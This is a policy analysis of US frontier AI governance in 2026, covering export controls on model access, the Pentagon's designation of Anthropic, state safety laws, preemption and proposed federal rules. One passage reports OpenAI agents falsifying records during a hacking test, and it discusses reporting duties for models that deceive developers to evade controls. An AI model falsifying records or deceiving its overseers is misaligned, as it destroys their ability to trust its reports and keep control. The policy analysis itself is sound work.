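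A customer of Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but receives no designs, and the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release. It cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

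The government has some reasonable replies. Loveless (2026) notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as physical goods. Officials could also argue that access to a model amounts to a release because a rival can copy much of the model's ability from its answers. The essay in the Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule does not cover the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

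*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. This would avoid the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on every answer, including help with a recipe. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the main factual disagreement. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" while the letter was still secret.

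The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who can handle the weights directly and weakest for ordinary customers, who were the great majority of those affected. But controlling employees' access could have delayed fixing the safeguards by excluding some of the researchers who knew how.

Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers under the 2018 act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never decided whether using a model is an export. The government can still claim that it is. If future orders are as short-lived, they may also end before a judge can rule.

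### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Defense Department and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It would not let the military use Claude, its family of models, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on permission for "all lawful uses", and negotiations failed.

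On 27 February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

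The department had a legitimate concern about reliability, because a commander needs to know in advance what a system will do. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Another argument, based on democratic principle, is that elected officials, rather than a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out.

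A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually stop buying, but the supply chain designation also stopped other companies from using Anthropic's products in their defence work. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Government contracts provide less than 1% of the company's revenue, so much of that loss probably came from contractors and other private customers. The designation did not end all use of Anthropic's models within the Pentagon, as the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was experimenting with versions of Mythos in August.

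The department used two similar laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
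| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not make Anthropic an adversary. She also found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She wrote that the evidence showed "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and gave no basis for believing the company would sabotage its models, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

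The appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company "manipulates" a model by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He also accepted that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop deliberate subversion, such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that an American company does not commit subversion by openly building limits into its product.

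Katsas's reading could affect safety measures well beyond surveillance and weapons. Developers train nearly every frontier model to refuse some requests, so the department could treat almost any refusal as manipulation if it wanted the model to comply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) suggests that even a software company's ability to cut off a customer for not paying might qualify. The department would still have to find that the risk was significant and that it had no milder option, but the court was willing to defer to Hegseth on both points.

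In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has overturned three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The designation under section 4713 remains in force, although Judge Lin has permanently blocked the other designation.

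Sacks denied that the June order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Hegseth celebrated the order and wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. His post made the government's neutral explanation harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility.

### Emergency powers as regulation

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June order was the predictable result of having no proper process. When officials learn of a possible danger and no law sets out how to check it or respond, they use whatever powers they have. Those powers then become the regulation, with no published standard and no remedy between private pressure and a shutdown. Rasser's argument doesn't depend on whether officials wanted to punish Anthropic. Even if Amazon's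 warning was correct, officials should have followed a process for testing it, hearing the developer's answer and choosing a proportionate response.

Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers. Opponents often warn that the industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the current system is already open to capture, since one company's private warning led within about a day to the withdrawal of another company's product. Kessler disputes that the warning caused the government's order, but it is hard to know without a public record.

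Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair law. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) describes what a fair procedure might include. Officials would have to give written reasons for any restriction, allow an appeal to a different authority, and let the company release its model if they didn't finish the review by a deadline.

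The argument for keeping the emergency powers without adding a regulator is that they burden developers only when something seems to have gone wrong. Before June, the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It acted about a day after Jassy's call and withdrew the controls 18 days later. A rule holding every frontier model for 30 days would have kept Fable 5 off the market longer and delayed its competitors' models too. A permanent agency could also add requirements over the years. Kessler made this argument briefly when he told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

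Speed is the weakest part of that argument, because a law can provide for emergency orders as well as routine reviews, as Rasser proposes. Comparing 18 days with 30 also ignores that customers can plan around a delayed launch, whereas a sudden withdrawal may break systems they have already built.

Security powers can also affect companies when officials aren't using them. Kessler told the committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order. The shutdown may have influenced OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government might take similar action again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

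Anthropic's experience also supports an objection to Rasser's proposal. A permanent power to review models would give officials hostile to a company a chance to obstruct every release. Rasser would include safeguards against political pressure, but a determined president might overcome them. A statute does not automatically restrain officials either. Hegseth acted under two laws that Congress had written specifically for supply chain risks, and the courts disagreed largely because the word "subvert" appeared in one law and "manipulate" in the other. The protection companies got from an AI review law would depend just as heavily on its wording, and on judges' willingness to question the government's security claims.

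## Should the race with China override state safety laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Since 2025, the Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws, a step known as preemption, partly because it thinks they hold the country back in its race with China. This applies the competitiveness argument to state laws rather than to a national regulator's rules.

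### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill than any of the current laws. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely, and operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even committed supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found it too burdensome at the time.

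Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Critics also thought a fixed computing threshold would soon become obsolete, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and several states shifted from liability to transparency.

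Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and imposed most duties only on companies with large revenues, so it does even less about small but dangerous models. However, starting by January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

### What the three laws require

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and all put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue over $500 million. They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

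Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws, and the table below relies mainly on it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the safety framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Published by the time of release | Report on the model | Report on the model | Report on the model |
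| Continuing duty of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
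| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The report on a new model describes its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. California lets developers publish all this on the day of release, with no waiting period. SB 53 also doesn't set a standard that the model must meet. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, developers only have to say whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. None of the three laws requires government approval before a release.

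SB 53 can still restrain a release indirectly. A large developer must comply with its own framework, so if it has promised to hold back any model above a certain level of danger, it can face a penalty for releasing one. But under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed that rule.

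California and Illinois also regulate some activity before a model's release. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits.

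### The first year of SB 53

Outsiders still have little evidence of how well developers comply with SB 53. Companies report incidents and internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries in 2027.

Only California's attorney general can sue to enforce SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the attorney general would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law does protect employees responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation.

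The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls the law "a critical first step" but says California needs better ways to evaluate models and check companies' claims. It says the state must also prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. Basic choices remain, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

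The accidents of 2026 show why the reporting gap matters. SB 53 requires a developer to report loss of control that causes death or injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. The OpenAI agents that falsified records during the Hugging Face breach were in a test of hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report them.

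It is also hard to tell how much the law has changed companies' behaviour. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, though not all did so consistently. The law's influence on other states is clearer, since New York and Illinois copied much of it.

### The campaign to override the states

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill Act. When it faced opposition in the Senate, Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt state rules on children's online safety and copyright. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. By November, Republicans were looking for another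 way to preempt state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

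The Federal Trade Commission added to the pressure in July 2026 by proposing a policy statement that federal law already displaces some state AI laws where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main legal objection, that neither a president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law. Trump's order evidently didn't deter New York and Illinois, whose governors both signed their frontier laws after it.

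But federal pressure can work without a court ruling. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable" frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado weakened its law on AI in schools, hospitals and businesses while the Justice Department and Musk's xAI were suing over it.

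In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected, warning that the technology industry would use the preemption provision in court to get state measures struck down.

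The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The November elections changed the prospects for preemption. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill's preemption into a floor, so states could keep rules that protect the public more than the federal law does, but not weaker ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could veto such a bill, and the Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The December order and its task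 force remain, but a moratorium like the one the Senate rejected in 2025 now looks very unlikely to pass.

### Do differing state laws help China?

State laws could help China if meeting several sets of rules took enough time or money to slow American research. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have few conflicting requirements. California and New York require identical frameworks and reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that reports every ordinary incident within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Latham & Watkins told clients that companies already prepared for the California and New York laws would not need significant new spending to comply with the Illinois law for more than a year.

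The similarity comes partly from how the laws developed. CSIS found that legislators learned from one another and dropped their most controversial provisions. Once California settled on a version that could pass, New York's law and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved closer to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate there as well as in the rest of the country.

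The costs also look small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Even if separate state laws tripled Scott Alexander's estimate of yearly testing costs, the total would be 0.3% of a $25 billion training run.

Supporters of preemption are right that Chinese developers mostly escape these laws, because the models they have released fall below the computing threshold. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have covered some cheaper models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, probably in response to DeepSeek's R1, but legislators removed the provision. American companies bear a burden that their Chinese rivals don't, but it is too small to reduce a lead measured in months by much.

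The complaint about differing rules is stronger for laws on how people and businesses use AI. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, points to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He argues that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

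CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Still, China's strongest claim to a lead is in adoption, so rules that slow adoption could affect national power even if they never delay a frontier model.

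Yet the FRONTIER Act wouldn't remove most of those rules. It exempts state laws on the businesses and people who use AI, and laws that protect children. As introduced, it would restrict states in the area where their laws are most alike, while leaving many of the laws that differ in place.

A better argument for preempting state frontier laws is that they may not stay similar. R Street Institute's *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance* objects that California's AI laws affect companies far beyond the state's borders. In September 2026 California created a system for registering AI auditors, though it doesn't require developers to get an audit. Days later, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Newsom ordered work on further steps, which might include independent verifiers inside frontier companies and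 a government-verified "kill switch". A power to shut down models was one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047.

New York has also given a new state office the power to write rules for frontier developers, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If several states adopted different shutdown rules or required their own approval before release, a developer might have to build for the strictest large state or leave its market. That would be a much heavier burden than filing similar reports in three places. But this problem is only possible so far, and Congress could prevent it without abolishing the disclosure developers already provide.

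### What one federal standard would change

Companies complain that state rules differ and that they are burdensome. A single standard would solve the first problem, but its effect on the second would depend on what it required. If Congress copied SB 53, developers would avoid some duplicate filings but otherwise do much the same work. OpenAI proposed something similar in June 2026, calling for a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If Congress required much less than the states do, companies would save more, but mostly because the rules were weaker, not because they were uniform.

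Some people who don't want heavy regulation also support mandatory disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The institute had earlier argued that a moratorium on AI development would give China an enormous advantage, so someone can take the race seriously and still accept laws like these.

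Trahan's floor would guarantee minimum requirements everywhere, but states could still add different ones above it. A ceiling would give companies one set of rules and stop states from responding if those rules proved too weak. Fiefia said of the proposed three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If companies released two generations of models a year, six would come out before a state could act.

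The states mainly reply that Congress has enacted nothing to replace their laws. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. Fiefia, a Republican, makes the same point, but he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave matters such as fraud and deepfakes to the states.

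Past federal preemption lends some support to both sides. Another study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the others, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. Each of these reasons could justify a federal law on frontier models. But the study also found that Congress does not typically remove state laws without a federal replacement.

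California and Illinois already allow for a federal replacement. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law preempts it, and California can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision. Removing the state laws before a replacement exists would save American developers little time, because the laws don't require them to get permission before releasing a model. It would also leave the federal government relying mostly on emergency powers and the access that developers grant voluntarily.

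## Which binding federal rules have been proposed, and how do they answer the competitiveness argument?

Members of Congress, OpenAI and Anthropic have all proposed binding federal rules for frontier models, but none had become law by early December 2026. Most of the proposals try to limit the harm to competitiveness by exempting small developers, letting testing run alongside a company's other work, and allowing the government to stop a model only in an emergency or not at all. Each of these choices saves developers time but also makes it easier for a dangerous model to get past the safeguards.

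### The main proposals

In December 2024 five senators from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against extreme risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce*. The sponsors answered the competitiveness argument by making the office responsible for competitiveness too. It would have had to ensure that the American AI industry "remains dominant over our foreign adversaries", according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

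Hawley and Blumenthal proposed stricter rules in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. The Energy Department would run the tests, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that did not comply could not release its model.

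Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combined transparency duties, outside audits and security testing. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

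The developers made their own proposals. OpenAI published "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI" on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic (2026) published its own framework eight days later. In October Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. On 30 November Amodei set out five legislative principles that go well beyond that bill.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Main risks | Who tests | Power to stop a model |
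|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Loss of control, scheming and others | Energy Department | No release without compliance |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | "The most capable" models, with no threshold yet | Cyber, biological and other weapons, loss of control, self-improving AI | CAISI | None |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research a year | Biological, cyber, loss of control, automated research | The developer, then an outside evaluator | A choice of options, from fines to bans |
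| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with the heaviest duties on the largest companies | Weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, loss of control | Licensed private verifiers | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The largest developers | Biological, cyber, loss of control | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Order from a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
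| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Frontier models, from the start of training or internal use | Biological, cyber, loss of control, other national security risks | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Can block a release or a training run |

Other bills are narrower or more drastic. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sanders and Casar accept the loss of competitiveness that the proposals in the table are meant to avoid.

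Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 framework may matter more in the new Congress, because she could chair the Senate Commerce Committee. The framework would have independent auditors verify that developers meet federal safeguards before releasing a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This is closer to pre-release approval than the FRONTIER Act or either company's June proposal.

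### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act would require every developer of a frontier model to publish a report on it by the day of release and to tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. These are companies that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years.

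"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the government. The verifier would judge whether a company's promises are good enough, while the yearly audit checks whether the company has kept them. The verifier's review would cover models used only inside the company as well as those on sale.

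The verifier reports to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any weakness, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately break an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

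The act doesn't require developers to get permission before a release, so it would ordinarily delay a launch very little. An emergency order could delay a company far longer. A provisional and a final order together could last 135 days, which is longer than a three-month lead and almost two-thirds of a seven-month one. But other American developers could keep working, so the country's lead would shrink less than the company's.

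The act requires enough risk reduction that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet reliably measure the benefits or the risk. The act also doesn't say what counts as a benefit, so a developer could use the competitiveness argument to meet the safety standard by counting staying ahead of China as a benefit. If officials accepted Bessent's view that nothing else will matter if China wins, that benefit could justify almost any risk.

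### Anthropic's three positions

Anthropic's June framework left open how the government should block unsafe models. In one version, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own opinion of the danger. Its remedies could include banning the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation.

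The October draft bill was weaker. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend the model. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, which excluded automated AI research, one of the four risks in the June framework.

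A month later Amodei asked for much more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the five principles:

1. Developers assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers examine it, and the government can block it if it is unsafe.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one.
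5. Developers must meet safety thresholds before they go further.

Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei considered capping the computing power used for research in September. Amodei now prefers to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities, because a developer can then earn the right to continue by making its models safer. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train.

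The waiting period is the part most likely to shrink a lead, because the delays add up with each model. Yet Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI considers the proposed waits too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration.

Amodei answers the competitiveness argument by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Mowshowitz agrees, and reports that Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chips. If the United States loses its advantage in chips, Amodei's principles will be harder to sustain than the FRONTIER Act.

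Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He points out that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was the October draft, which contained few of the essay's ideas. He suggests drafting the strong bill that Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it would support that bill.

### What the cost-saving choices give up

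In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that a rule whose benefits are uncertain should target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, impose little burden if the danger never appears, and avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. The Institute for Progress, the research group behind the list, favours strong competition with China but wants Congress to require more disclosure about automated AI research.

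Exempting smaller companies through thresholds is the simplest way to reduce the burden, since the largest companies can easily afford tests. But a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending limits to enter the FRONTIER Act's top group. An investor-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore spend $20 billion on a dangerous model without needing a verifier or even a published safety framework. Anthropic's framework closes this gap by covering companies that exceed either a revenue or a spending limit.

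Training methods also improve, so a model below today's computing threshold may soon be as capable as one above it. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a new definition would need Congress's approval.

A lower threshold can help American companies compete. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest released Chinese models fall below Congress's usual threshold but above Anthropic's. Under Anthropic's threshold, a Chinese developer would face the same duties as its American rivals if it sold such a model in the United States and earned or spent enough.

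**Fixed deadlines** limit how long a developer waits. OpenAI would make its most capable models undergo a CAISI test before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model. If CAISI missed the deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

Fatima Faisal Khan, who analysed OpenAI's proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a short extension, which would delay the developer a little longer.

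Under OpenAI's plan, even a completed test would not block a model's release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response, and could face lawsuits if the model later caused severe harm. This might be enough for a flaw that the company can fix after release, but it is much weaker protection against a biological attack or harm from open weights, which nobody can recall.

Overlapping tests save time because engineers can keep working while outsiders test the model. OpenAI would let private testers examine a model before or during the government's review. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring assessments every six months, regardless of release dates. A company that launches two generations a year could therefore have a new model in public use for months before the next assessment.

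The act reduces this risk. Verifiers must report within seven days if they decide that new abilities have invalidated an earlier finding, and the government can order an extra assessment at any time. But both safeguards depend on someone noticing the problem between assessments.

**Licensed private testers** can add staff faster than a government agency can. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls using them a "regulatory markets" approach. Khan sees little need for it while there are only about five frontier developers, and thinks the government might start sooner by testing their models itself. Private testers make more sense if the number of models grows quickly.

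A company that chooses and pays its own tester will be tempted to choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests having the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in important cases. The FRONTIER Act lets companies choose, but a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved proves inadequately protected. The act also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few firms might take the work without that protection, but it also means that a careless verifier risks little more than losing its business.

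**Exceptions for defence** address the fear that safety rules will hold back the armed forces. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons can also delay the public report if it sends the report to the Commerce Department. The weakness is that a military model can escape control too, and a mistake in a weapons system could be harder to undo than one in a chatbot.

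Some safety duties could protect the US lead in AI rather than reduce it. For example, Anthropic's proposal would require developers to secure their model weights, test their defences and report attempts at distillation.

### A "DMV for AI"

David Sacks calls federal pre-release review a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. The comparison is fair for a system in which no model can launch until an official approves it. Amodei gives a slower example, reporting that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. A company that released two generations of models a year would release about 15 in that time.

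The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer launch unless the Commerce Secretary intervenes. It is also weak against OpenAI's plan, under which an agency that takes too long loses its chance to test. It is stronger against Cantwell's framework, because a company might have to wait if no approved auditor were free, and auditors with the right skills are likely to be scarce at first. A law could allow provisional release when no auditor was available, but that would again allow untested models to be released.

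### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Axios reported that Sacks also called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules it is supposed to obey. Trump seemed equally suspicious in September, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

Aviation history partly answers the competitiveness argument. Airlines and aircraft makers urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed that passengers would not fly in large numbers until the government made flying safer. AI companies may also want regulation because their customers are frightened, and the largest may want rules that they can meet more easily than newcomers can.

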